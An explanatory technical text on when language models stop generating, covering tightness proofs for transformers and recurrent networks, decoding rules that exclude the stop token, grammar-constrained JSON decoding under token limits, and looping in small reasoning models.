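The two-letter model gets stuck because it can't stop after a b. Du and colleagues show that a model can also write forever when its stopping chance is above zero after every text. Their example is a small recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a hidden state from step to step. At each step, it either writes the same letter again or stops. Its hidden state is a number t that starts at 0 and rises by 1 at each step. The letter gets a score of t and the stop token a score of 0. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the stopping chance is 1/(eᵗ + 1).

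The network's chance of ending at each step, if it hasn't already ended, is 50% at first, then 27%, 12% and 4.7%, and it never reaches zero. But only about 70.2% of runs ever end, and the rest go on forever. A run still going after ten steps has about one chance in 14,000 of ever ending, even though it could stop at any later step.

A positive chance of stopping at every step is not necessary for tightness either. Suppose a model can't stop at odd-numbered steps and stops with probability 0.1 at even-numbered ones. The chance that it is still writing after 2n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows, so the model is tight.

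### The exact criterion

What decides the matter is how much stopping chance builds up over time. Let h(t) again be the average stopping chance at step t over all runs still going, with each run weighted by its probability. The model is tight if and only if one of two things holds:

- h(t) = 1 for some t, or
- h(1) + h(2) + h(3) + … = ∞.

If h(t) is 1 at some step, every run has ended by that step. Otherwise, we must connect the sum with the survival probability S(n), which is the product of 1 − h(t) over the steps. Du and colleagues use the Borel–Cantelli lemmas for this, but two simple inequalities are enough.

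Suppose first that the sum is infinite. Since 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, S(n) is at most e raised to the power −(h(1) + … + h(n)). The exponent falls without limit, so S(n) goes to zero and the model is tight.

Now suppose the sum is finite. Then the stopping chances from some step N onward add up to less than 1/2. The probability of stopping at one of those steps cannot exceed that sum, so a run that reaches step N has at least an even chance of continuing forever. A run has a positive chance of reaching step N because none of the earlier stopping chances is 1, so the model is not tight.

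For the recurrent network above, the chances of stopping at each step add up to about 0.96, a finite sum, so the network leaks. If the chance of stopping at step t falls only as fast as 1/(t+1), the sum is infinite and the model is tight.

The average must include only the runs that are still going. In the two-letter model, the chance of stopping after an a is always 10%, but a growing share of the surviving runs are stuck on b. The average falls from 10% after the first letter to about 0.6% after the tenth, and the averages over all steps add up to a finite number.

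Calculating h(t) for a real model is impractical because it involves every possible text of a given length, so Du and colleagues mostly use a simpler test. A model is tight if its chance of stopping at step t is at least f(t), whatever the text so far, and the sum f(1) + f(2) + … is infinite. A model passes this test if f(t) is a positive constant, or if it alternates between zero and a positive constant.

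### Models with finitely many states

A bigram model needs to remember only the last letter, so it has one state for each letter. A model with finitely many states is tight if and only if every state it can reach from the start has some path to a stop.

A run that enters a state with no path to a stop never ends, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose there are Q states and each has a path to a stop. The shortest such path takes at most Q steps, and there are finitely many states, so the chance of stopping within the next Q steps is always at least some positive number c. The chance that a run continues past k blocks of Q steps is then at most (1 − c)ᵏ. This bound also makes the average length finite and very long runs exponentially rare.

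A matrix formula gives the exact probability of ending. First remove every state that the start cannot reach or that cannot reach a stop. Write s for the row of starting probabilities of the remaining states, P for the matrix of probabilities of moving from one to another, and r for the column of their stopping chances. Then

probability of ending = s (I − P)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + P + P² + P³ + …, so the formula adds up the probabilities of stopping after each possible number of moves.

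In the two-letter model, the first step leaves only the state for a. The formula becomes 1 × 1/(1 − 0.7) × 0.1, or 1/3, as before. If the state for b were kept, its row of I − P would contain only zeros and the inverse would not exist.

Du and colleagues also describe a repaired version, in which the model stops after a b with probability 0.1 and writes another b otherwise. Both states now have a path to a stop, and the formula gives

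(1, 0) × [[3.33, 6.67], [0, 10]] × (0.1, 0.1) = 1.

The entries in the first row of the inverse are the average numbers of a's and b's in a text, which add up to ten letters.

N-gram models, which predict each word from the last few words instead of one letter, are always tight (they stop with probability 1) if their probabilities come from counting in a collection of finished texts. Each context in the model occurred in a text that ended, so the model always has a nonzero chance of stopping by generating the rest of that text.

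A large language model with a limited context window also has finitely many states. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats every text that fits in the window as a state, and the oldest token drops out when the window is full. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000, there are more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ states, so the matrix formula is useless. But the reachability test is trivial, because softmax gives the stop token a positive probability in every state. This argument depends on the window being finite, because a transformer that could attend to a text of any length would have infinitely many states, like the leaking recurrent network.

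### Why transformers are tight

Du and colleagues prove that such a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, is tight anyway if it has a fixed number of layers and a softmax output. They do this by tracking how large the vectors inside the network can become.

1. Each token enters as a vector, the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. The vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many token vectors. The proof takes every coordinate of a position vector to lie between −1 and 1. All input vectors therefore lie in one closed and bounded region, however long the text is.
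2. An attention layer replaces each vector with a weighted average of the vectors up to that position. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the average can't be longer than the longest vector that goes into it. This is true of ten vectors or ten billion. In practice the layer also multiplies the vectors by fixed matrices, which can raise the limit only by a fixed factor.
3. The other operations in a layer act on each vector separately and are continuous. A continuous function maps a closed and bounded region to another closed and bounded region.
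4. Since the number of layers is fixed, the final vectors also lie in a closed and bounded region that doesn't depend on the length of the text.
5. Softmax turns the final vector into a stopping chance that is always above zero and varies continuously with the vector. On a closed and bounded region, a continuous function attains its minimum. The stopping chance therefore has a minimum, ε, which is greater than zero.

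The probability of passing n tokens is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. This proves tightness and also limits the average length to at most 1/ε. The floor applies after every text, so both results hold for any prompt, including one written by an attacker.

This argument doesn't always apply to recurrent networks, because a recurrent network updates its hidden state with each new token. Each update can make the state larger, so its size may have no limit that holds for sequences of every length.

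The assumption about positions is mild. The sines and cosines of the original transformer lie between −1 and 1, and a finite table of learned position vectors is also bounded. Many newer models use rotary encodings, which rotate the vectors that determine the attention weights. This changes the weights, but attention still outputs a weighted average, so the argument still holds. The argument can fail if the network receives the position number as an input. Without normalisation layers, a transformer could carry that number through to its output and reproduce the stopping chance of 1/(eᵗ + 1).

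The softmax output matters more. Du and colleagues note that their proof doesn't apply to sparse output distributions, which can give some tokens a probability of exactly zero. If the stop token is among them after enough texts, its probability no longer has a positive lower bound. Truncated sampling can also remove this bound, even when the model has a softmax output.

### What the floor is worth

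The proof shows that ε exists but doesn't establish how large it is. If the floor is one in a billion, the average output could be as long as a billion tokens, which would take nearly four months to write at 100 tokens a second. If the stopping chance stayed at that floor, only one run in a thousand would end within the first million tokens.

Stopping probabilities this low are easy to reach, as happened with the small Qwen3 model and its teacher's stop token. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the stop token's probability is under one in a billion if its score is 21 below another token's.

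The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵ rounds to zero, so a computer can give the stop token a probability of exactly zero even when the exact value is positive. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) describes how, in practice, a full context window normally ends a run that the stop token fails to end.

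The theorem helps diagnose a transformer with a softmax output that seems to run forever. The cause must be a very low chance of stopping, the decoding rule, or rounding.

### How fast a recurrent network may grow

Some recurrent networks are tight for the same reason as transformers. If the function applied at each step has bounded outputs, as tanh and the sigmoid function do, the hidden state is bounded and the probability of stopping at each step stays above some positive constant. The leaking network above uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero but leaves positive ones unchanged, so its outputs have no upper bound.

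For unbounded networks, Du and colleagues give a condition on the rate of growth. Let H(t) be the greatest length that the hidden state can have after t tokens. Each token also has an output vector, and its score is the product of that vector with the hidden state. Let k be the greatest distance between the stop token's output vector and any other token's. The network is tight if, from some point on,

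k × H(t) ≤ log t.

No other token's score can exceed the stop token's by more than k × H(t). With V ordinary tokens in the vocabulary, the chance of stopping is therefore at least 1/(1 + V × exp(k × H(t))). Under the condition, this is at least 1/(1 + Vt), and these lower bounds add up to infinity, as the harmonic series does. In the leaking network, k is 1 and the hidden state grows like t, which is far too fast to meet the condition.

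The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a fast-growing hidden state is harmless if it makes the stop token more likely. The guarantee can also be very weak. If a model with V = 50,000 ordinary tokens had a stopping chance of exactly 1/(1 + Vt) at step t, half of its runs would still be going after about 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ tokens. Running such a model could never show that it is tight.

### When no algorithm can decide

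Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with ReLU, whether it is tight. They build on a 1995 result by Siegelmann and Sontag, who showed that a recurrent network can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The network carries out one step of the machine for each token it reads. One of its values is 1 at the step when the machine halts and 0 at every other step.

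Chen and colleagues use this signal to control the stop token. The network writes a single letter, whose score rises by 1 at each step, while the stop token's score at first falls by 1. If the machine never halts, the stop token's score keeps falling, and the network ends with a probability of less than 15%. If the machine halts at step T, the signal switches on a term that adds 3 to the stop token's score at every later step. That score then rises by 2 at a time and overtakes the letter's at around step 3T + 5. As the gap grows, the chance of stopping at each step approaches 1, so the network ends with probability one.

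The network is thus tight exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether a network is tight would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Chen and colleagues also show that, even for tight networks, no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of its most probable output.

These networks need unlimited precision because they store the machine's entire memory in the digits of a few numbers. At a fixed precision, the hidden state can take only finitely many values, so the reachability test gives an answer in principle. The undecidability result rules out an algorithm that decides whether any given idealised network is tight, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular network is tight.

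Training removes this problem for grammars but not for language models. Chen and colleagues describe a two-layer network trained on a single text, the letter a. The network stops with probability 1/2 at each of the first two steps, which is the best fit to this text if the probability must be the same at both steps. From the third step on, a counter pushes the stopping probability rapidly toward zero. The training text is too short to reach the counter, so the training signal is zero and the network doesn't change. About 15% of its runs never end. The example is contrived, since training has to start at exactly these settings, but it shows why a model that fits finite texts can still fail to stop once its output is longer than those texts.

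### Transformers that compute without sampling

Undecidability applies to transformers even though they are all tight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers can carry out any computation a Turing machine can if they write out intermediate steps. Some of those computations never end, and the paper's definitions explicitly allow infinite outputs.

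The two results are compatible because Jiang and colleagues always take the token with the highest score instead of sampling. Suppose the stop token has a probability of 0.4 after every text and some other token has 0.6. Sampling usually ends the output within a few tokens, but taking the highest-scoring token never ends it, even though the stop token's probability has a positive floor. For these idealised transformers, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the output will reach the token that signals success.

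Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object to applying such results to deployed models. They argue that most of the proofs, including this one, let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the text, whereas both are fixed in a deployed model. How the surrounding software handles text that no longer fits then determines what the model can compute. A system that repeatedly summarises the older text needs only constant working memory, while one that slides the window along a queue of tokens needs memory that grows in proportion to the input.

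In both cases, a system with a deterministic decoding rule has only finitely many possible configurations for a given input, so it must either stop or return to an earlier configuration and repeat forever. Whether it stops is therefore decidable in principle, although there are far too many configurations to check. This changes if the software gives the model unlimited external memory or lets it run programs. Cui and colleagues point out that a system that can execute Python is Turing-complete whatever the model does. The halting problem then applies to the programs the model runs, even if all of the model's own outputs are short.

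## How decoding rules can keep a model from ending

A transformer with a softmax output is tight, meaning that text sampled from its exact probabilities ends with probability one. Most software changes these probabilities with a decoding rule before sampling, and many of these rules set the probability of some tokens to zero. If a rule does this to the stop token at every step, the output never ends, even though the model is tight.

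### Common decoding rules

Suppose a model has just finished a clause and gives "and" a probability of 0.40, "but" 0.25, "or" 0.20, the stop token 0.10 and "yet" 0.05. Greedy decoding picks "and". Top-k sampling with k = 2 keeps "and" and "but", rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and draws one of them. Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it keeps "and", "but" and "or", which total 0.85, and excludes the stop token. With a threshold of 0.9, it keeps the stop token too.

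Temperature sampling keeps every token but divides all the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which favours the most likely tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, the rule turns into greedy choice.

| Rule | Tokens it can pick | Chance of stopping here |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | all five | 10% |
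| Temperature 0.5 | all five | 3.6% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.9 | "and", "but", "or", stop | 10.5% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.8 | "and", "but", "or" | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | "and", "but" | 0 |
| Greedy choice | "and" | 0 |

Beam search works on several partial texts at once. In each round, it extends each of them with every possible token, computes the probability of each result, and keeps the k most probable. The number k is the beam width, and beam search with a width of one is the same as greedy decoding.

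People discard tokens for good reasons. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that plain sampling picks very unlikely tokens too often, which makes text incoherent, while greedy choice can get stuck in repetition. Top-k and nucleus sampling are compromises between the two. Searching harder for the single most probable text can instead produce text that ends too early. With translation models, an exact search often returned an empty output.

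An output can still end if the decoding rule excludes the stop token at one step, or even at most steps. It becomes endless only if, at every step, the stop token is either excluded or not sampled.

### A tight model that never ends

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, proved that a decoding rule can exclude the end token at every step. They call a rule incomplete if it always leaves out at least one token. Their theorem states that there is a tight model from which such rules produce endless text with probability one, even if they leave out only the least probable token.

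The proof builds a small recurrent network. A version with two letters, a and b, and a stop token shows how it works. The hidden state has two parts:

1. The first part is a positive number x, which the network replaces with tanh(2x) at each step. The tanh of a positive number is positive and less than 1, so x always stays between 0 and 1. If x starts at about 0.96, it stays there.
2. The second part has a counter for each token, which starts at zero, goes up when the network writes that token, and always stays below 1. The counters make each choice depend on all the earlier tokens, which Welleck and colleagues require of a recurrent language model.

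A letter's score is x plus its counter. The stop token's score is −x plus its own counter, which is still zero because the network has never generated that token. Every letter therefore has a positive score and the stop token has a negative one, so the stop token ranks last at every step.

All the scores are bounded, so the model is tight. Its stop token always has a probability between 2% and 7%, and plain sampling ends the text after fewer than 40 tokens on average. Greedy decoding and top-k sampling with k = 2 never end the text. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 never ends it either, because the probabilities of the two letters always total more than 0.93.

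Beam search with a width of two also fails to terminate. Adding either a or b to any partial text gives a more probable result than adding the stop token, so a finished text is never among the two candidates the search keeps.

### How often trained networks failed to stop

The theorem relies on a network built for the purpose, so Welleck and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained two kinds of recurrent network, a simple tanh network and an LSTM, which has gates that control what the hidden state retains, on sentences from Wikipedia. Both kinds have bounded hidden states and are therefore tight. The networks had to complete sentences from their first ten tokens. Welleck and colleagues counted an output as non-terminating if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text.

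| Rule | Simple network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy choice | 12.35% | 1.53% |
| Beam search, width 2 | 1.38% | 0.07% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

These are averages over ten training runs, and the greedy figure for the simple network varied by about five percentage points between runs. Welleck and colleagues also tested the smallest version of GPT-2, a transformer from OpenAI, after further training on Wikipedia. Under greedy choice, 37.91% of its outputs reached the maximum length, which was lower for this test, at 500 tokens.

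A cut-off at 1,500 tokens can't show that an output would have gone on forever. In *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, Choi, Cho and Lee (2022) provide better evidence. They followed greedy outputs from similar recurrent networks to lengths on the order of 100,000 tokens, and the share still running did not fall toward zero.

Many of the long outputs were loops, such as "of the Order of the Order" repeated. Greedy decoding cannot leave a loop if the loop's next token always ranks first. Top-k sampling with k = 2 almost eliminated the problem, probably because a second candidate gives the model a chance to leave the loop at each step. These networks are tiny by today's standards, and repetition in current reasoning models also has other causes.

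### Keeping the stop token among the candidates

The simplest fix is to add the stop token to the candidates whenever the rule would drop it. In the example with "and" and "but", top-k sampling with k = 2 would then choose among three tokens with a total probability of 0.75. The stop token's chance would be 0.10/0.75, or 13%, compared with 10% under plain sampling.

Rescaling never lowers a candidate's probability, because the candidates' original probabilities total at most 1. The stop token's probability is therefore always at least as high as the one the model gave it. If the model's probability for the stop token has a positive floor, the rescaled probability does too. The output then ends with probability one, and its length has a finite average but no hard bound.

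In the experiments, the rate of non-terminating outputs with this repair was 0.00% under top-k sampling. Under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.2, 0.04% of the simple network's outputs still reached the 1,500-token cut-off, down from 0.06%, as did 0.01% of the LSTM's, down from 0.13%. Welleck and colleagues attribute these cases to the cut-off, since an output that reached it might have ended later.

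The repair needs no retraining, but it again lets the model stop in mid-sentence, which discarding unlikely tokens had prevented. Suppose that in the middle of sentences the stop token has a probability of 0.001 and the two most likely words have a combined probability of 0.65. Top-k sampling with k = 2 would never stop there. With the stop token added to those two words, the chance of stopping is about 0.0015 per token, and over 500 such tokens more than half of all outputs would break off in mid-sentence.

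The repair also can't help greedy choice, which has only one candidate. If the rule can't change, the model has to.

### A stopping chance that only rises

Welleck and colleagues' second repair is the self-terminating model, which computes the stop token's probability separately from the softmax. At each step t, the network outputs a factor c(t), which can be no larger than 1 − ε. The constant ε is a small number that the developer sets before training. The chance of continuing at step t is the product of all the factors so far:

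chance of continuing at step t = c(1) × c(2) × … × c(t)

The ordinary tokens divide the chance of continuing among themselves by softmax, and the stop token gets the rest of the probability. Each step multiplies the chance of continuing by a factor of at most 1 − ε, where ε > 0. By step t, that chance is therefore at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, which goes to zero as t grows.

This gives greedy decoding a hard bound on output length. Once the stop token's probability passes one half, it is the most likely token, so greedy decoding picks it. That happens after at most about 0.69/ε tokens, or 693 tokens when ε is 0.001. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 also has a hard bound, about 2.3/ε tokens, because the stop token is the only candidate left once its probability passes 0.9. Top-k sampling with k of 2 or more always keeps another candidate, so its average length is finite but it has no hard bound.

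The experiments fit these bounds. With ε at 0.001, no greedy output from either recurrent network reached 1,500 tokens. With ε at 0.0001, the bound is about 6,900 tokens, and a few outputs passed 1,500. For GPT-2, Welleck and colleagues set ε at 0.0025, which gives a bound of about 280 tokens. The share of greedy outputs reaching 500 tokens fell from 37.91% to zero.

GPT-2 became worse at predicting text, with its perplexity rising from 20.92 to 27.25. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. With ε at 0.001, perplexity rose proportionally less for the recurrent networks, from 186.4 to 191.6 for the simple network and from 178.2 to 186.0 for the LSTM.

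### Letting the stopping chance fall again

Choi and colleagues suspect that this loss comes from the rule that the chance of stopping can never fall. In their example, a model is trained on two texts, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." After "boy", the chance of stopping should be one half. If the model then writes the comma, the chance should drop almost to zero because no training text ends there, but the rule forbids that drop.

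A self-terminating model can't lower its stopping chance as the text goes on. If the chance is one half after "boy", it is at least one half after every later token. The second text has seven more tokens, counting punctuation, so the model would write all of them less than 1% of the time, when it should write them half the time. Training has to compromise by making the stopping chance after "boy" too low.

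Choi and colleagues' non-monotonic model uses only the current factor:

chance of continuing at step t = c(t) × (1 − ε)ᵗ

Here c(t) can be any number between 0 and 1, so the network can make the stopping chance high after a full stop and low again in the next sentence. The chance of continuing is still at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, so the hard bounds for greedy choice and nucleus sampling are the same as before. Choi and colleagues prove that outputs also end with probability one under top-k sampling and beam search.

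The new model predicted text about as well as an ordinary one. With ε at 0.00001, the new version of GPT-2 had a perplexity of 20.69, compared with 20.72 for the ordinary version and 21.16 for the self-terminating one. The recurrent networks gave similar results.

But the guarantee had little practical effect on GPT-2 with ε at 0.00001. Under greedy decoding, 23% of the non-monotonic model's outputs passed 1,000 tokens, compared with 27% for the ordinary model, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The effect was small because the guarantee only ensures that greedy decoding stops by about token 69,000, and GPT-2 can handle only 1,024 tokens. Raising ε to 0.0005 lowered the share to 7% but raised perplexity to 21.63.

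The self-terminating model did worse than the ordinary model. With ε at 0.00001 and a nucleus threshold of 0.2, 73% of its outputs ran past 1,000 tokens, compared with 25% for the ordinary model and 21% for the non-monotonic one. Choi and colleagues think the self-terminating model writes needlessly long texts because its probability of ending can never fall. Under top-k sampling with k of 2 or 4, none of the three models had this problem, so changing the decoding rule was more effective here than changing the model.

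Another drawback of the lower limit on the stopping chance is that it restricts how likely long sampled texts can be. The chance of continuing at step t is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, so the chance that a sampled output passes n tokens is at most the product of these limits over the first n steps, (1 − ε)^(n(n+1)/2). As n grows, this falls much faster than the single-step limit, (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| ε | Greedy choice must stop by token | Sampled outputs past 100 tokens, at most | Past 1,000, at most | Past 10,000, at most |
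|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 0.6% | practically none | practically none |
| 0.0001 | about 6,900 | 60% | practically none | practically none |
| 0.00001 | about 69,000 | 95% | 0.7% | practically none |
| 0.00000002 | about 35 million | nearly all | 99% | 37% |

A model that must write 10,000-token answers would need an ε of about 0.00000002 or less. Even at 0.00000002, the formula alone would cut off at least 63% of sampled outputs before that length, while greedy decoding could run to 35 million tokens. No value of ε both allows long sampled answers and stops a greedy loop quickly. Both designs suit short texts, but a plain token limit is a far better safeguard for long ones.

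### Output that has to fit a grammar

Programs that read a model's output often need it in an exact format, most commonly JSON, which writes data as names and values inside nested braces and brackets. Grammar-constrained decoding enforces such a format by pairing the model with a parser, a program that checks text against a grammar. At each step, the parser finds the tokens that would make the text impossible to complete. The software then applies a filter called a mask, which sets the probabilities of those tokens to zero and rescales the others.

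The mask also blocks the stop token while any bracket is open, so the stopping chance is exactly zero for most of the document. The proof that transformers are tight then no longer applies, and the masked model may not be tight. Suppose a format contains only matching brackets, and a document ends when its first bracket closes. If the masked model opens another bracket with probability 0.6 and closes one with probability 0.4, the number of open brackets changes in the same way as the number of unfinished symbols in the one-symbol grammar at p = 0.6. A third of the documents never end, even though every token is valid and the same model always ends when sampled without the mask.

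A limit on nesting depth restores the termination guarantee for sampling. The text can then always be finished within a fixed number of tokens, and the softmax gives that ending at least a fixed positive probability. Greedy decoding can still run forever without opening a bracket, because JSON allows any amount of whitespace between its symbols, and it will keep adding line breaks if another one is always the most probable valid token.

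This happens in commercial systems. OpenAI's JSON mode forces a model's output to be JSON. In *Malformed Function Calling JSON response*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes a warning from the company's documentation that developers must also ask for JSON in the prompt, because otherwise the model may produce an "unending stream of whitespace". A plausible reason is that without this instruction, the model gives nearly all its probability to ordinary prose, which the mask forbids, and whitespace is the most likely remaining token.

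Although the user had asked for JSON several times in the prompt, the model filled the rest of the token limit with tabs and line breaks in about 20% of calls, more often when the expected response was long. The 20% figure is one person's estimate for one application.

OpenAI now recommends a newer setting that also enforces a schema, which specifies the fields the output must contain and their types. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide lists both settings as producing valid JSON, but this holds only for outputs that finish. According to the guide, a response may be incomplete if it reaches the token limit.

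### Why a larger limit barely helps

*Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether raising the token limit helps when documents are cut off. It compared four existing constrained decoding tools on 100 JSON tasks, using three models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and raised the limit in steps from 512 to 4,096 tokens. At both the lowest and highest limits, between 79% and 93% of outputs matched the schema, depending on the tool and model.

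Collura and colleagues blame the masks, which let a model keep opening new structures but give it no signal to start closing them. This probably explains only a few of the failures, because they report that 95% to 100% of the outputs were valid JSON even at 512 tokens. Most of the failures were therefore complete documents that broke the schema, which extra tokens can't repair.

The times do suggest that outputs ran on. With the SynCode tool and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average time per output rose from 13 seconds at a limit of 512 tokens to 114 seconds at 4,096, roughly in proportion to the limit, as it would if nearly every output reached the limit. All the outputs were still valid JSON, so the extra text may have been whitespace, which JSON allows after the last bracket. With a Qwen model of similar size, SynCode took an average of 1.6 seconds at every limit.

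### Admitting only what can still be finished

A mask can take the limit into account. Kato and Tarashima (2026), in *TruncProof*, present a mask that admits a token only if some valid document starts with the text so far plus that token and still fits the limit. It works in four steps:

1. Before any text is written, the software computes the fewest tokens that can complete each kind of element in the grammar, such as a string, a number or a whole object. This is a shortest-path problem, and for JSON it takes about five seconds.
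2. During generation, the parser keeps a stack of everything the text still needs, such as a closing quotation mark, then a bracket, then a brace.
3. For each candidate token, the software adds up the fewest tokens that would complete the current element and everything left on the stack.
4. The mask admits the candidate if the text so far, the candidate and this remainder fit within the limit.

Suppose the text so far is `{"tags": ["a"` and each bracket or brace is one token. Closing the list and the object takes two tokens, `]` and `}`. With three tokens left, the mask allows a space, because two tokens would remain for the ending. It blocks a comma, because the list would then need another value, and the comma, the value and the two closing symbols would take at least four tokens. With two tokens left, the mask allows only `]`.

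If at least one valid document fits the limit at the start, this mask never leads to a dead end. It admits a token only if an ending that fits the remaining limit can follow, and the first token of that ending is admissible at the next step. The document is therefore complete by the time the model reaches the limit.

Kato and Tarashima tested the mask on the same 100 JSON tasks with a tight limit of 1.1 times the length of the correct answer. The table gives their results for Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. Outlines, an existing tool whose mask ignores the limit, had the highest share of valid outputs among the earlier methods. The tree search tries 20 possible continuations before choosing each token.

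| Method | Valid JSON | Exactly correct | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, greedy choice | 1% | 0% | 22 ms |
| Outlines, greedy choice | 36% | 22% | 459 ms |
| TruncProof, greedy choice | 100% | 21% | 26 ms |
| TruncProof, beam search | 100% | 37% | 61 ms |
| TruncProof, tree search | 100% | 58% | 518 ms |

Kato and Tarashima found that the earlier methods failed mainly because the models used tokens on whitespace that made the JSON easier to read. Asking for compact output in the prompt helped only slightly. Without a mask, it raised the share of valid outputs from 1% to 8%.

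Under greedy choice, the new mask produced no more correct answers than Outlines. It turned broken documents into valid but wrong ones, which may be a disadvantage for a program that would have detected a broken document and tried again. Greedy choice doesn't take the limit into account, so it uses tokens freely at first and then produces whatever ending still fits. Beam search and tree search compare whole continuations, so they can drop a wasteful beginning, but tree search took about 20 times as long per token as greedy choice.

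### Longer reach and stronger guarantees

TruncProof works only for grammars in which the parser can always choose the right rule from the next symbol. JSON has such a grammar, but many programming languages do not. Collura and colleagues extend the idea to every context-free grammar. Their method represents the grammar as a pushdown automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a stack. For each combination of state and stack, up to a chosen stack height, it computes the number of tokens in the shortest ending it can find. It then runs a beam search that rejects any text for which that ending is longer than the number of tokens left.

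The paper's example is a language of balanced parentheses followed by "x", with a limit of three tokens. The text can start with "x", which completes it, or with "(", which leaves two tokens for the required ")x". A second "(" would leave only one token when three more are needed, so the method rejects it. An ordinary mask would allow it and could end up with "(((". The method instead accepts ")" and then "x". It then compares the two finished texts, "x" and "()x", and returns "()x" because it has the higher score.

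Collura and colleagues prove that the method always returns a valid output if the distance at the start is within the limit. At each step, at least one text in the beam is either complete or has a known ending that fits within the remaining limit. The first token of that ending is always a candidate, because the software adds the automaton's suggestions to the model's most probable tokens. Taking that token reduces both the remaining limit and the length of the ending by one, so the ending still fits. The beam search rejects all other texts before choosing which to keep, so at least one text that is complete or has a fitting ending always remains.

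If the method finds no ending that fits, it reports this and returns nothing. This can happen even when a fitting ending exists, because the method examines stacks only up to the chosen height.

With a limit of 120 tokens, every JSON output from all three models was valid and matched its schema. The existing tools matched the schema in 77% to 90% of cases. The method's SQL queries were also always valid, but a valid query can still return the wrong answer. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 61% of the queries returned the right answer, compared with 54% without the constraint. Preparing the distances for SQL took 3 hours and 40 minutes, but this has to be done only once for each grammar.

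Much of the quality comes from the beam search. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and no beam search, 26% of the SQL queries returned the right answer; a beam width of four raised this to 51%. When the model provides only one candidate, the automaton often has to supply the token itself, based only on the grammar.

For formats without recursion, a finite table can hold the exact number of tokens needed to finish from every state. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) proves that a decoding rule using this table yields a valid output under every token limit that allows one, and that no less restrictive rule has the same guarantee. The rule excludes only tokens after which no valid ending fits within the limit, so if a looser rule allowed one of them and the model chose it, failure would be certain.

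Asadulaev tested the rule on a laptop, using a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with greedy decoding and a range of tight limits. With the rule, all 90 JSON outputs were valid, compared with 3 of 90 without it. For schemas that refer to themselves, such as a tree whose branches are also trees, 54 of 61 outputs were valid with the rule, compared with 2 without it.

One task was to describe an event and the people attending it. With a limit of 320 tokens, the output listed three people. With 48 tokens it listed one, a speaker whose name was just "Dr.", and with 32 tokens the venue was blank and the list of people was empty. All three outputs were valid JSON. A program can't tell from the last output alone whether nobody was attending or the limit left no room for their names.

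## Why reasoning models repeat themselves

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before its answer. No grammar defines when a chain of thought is complete, so a mask can't make it end as it can a JSON document. At any point the model can restate a fact, try another approach or start again, and in some runs it does so until it hits the token limit.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces one such run by OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, under greedy decoding. The model was given a problem from AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. The letters A to L are paired at random, each pair is written as a two-letter word with its letters in alphabetical order, and the six words are listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last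 word contains G.

The output starts by correctly counting all the possible pairings. It then explains over and over that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. After restating the question several times, it turns to the pairs that contain G, but there it returns to the same fact and never moves on, repeating sentences such as "the word is the two letters in order". It never makes the useful observation that no pair can consist of two letters from H to L, because that word would come after any word containing G.

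The larger model QwQ-32B, whose outputs OpenThinker3 was trained on, did get past this point. Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had each model continue it five times under greedy decoding. All five of the small model's continuations looped, and none of the large model's did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and asked GPT-5 to check them for key insights. GPT-5 found a key insight in 34 of the large model's continuations and in only 1 of the small model's.

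### How often models loop

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger model, the teacher. Pipis and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, several of them distilled, on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote 20 responses of up to 30,000 tokens to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. A response counted as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times.

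| Model | Responses that loop at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B, distilled from QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, distilled from QwQ-32B | 10% |
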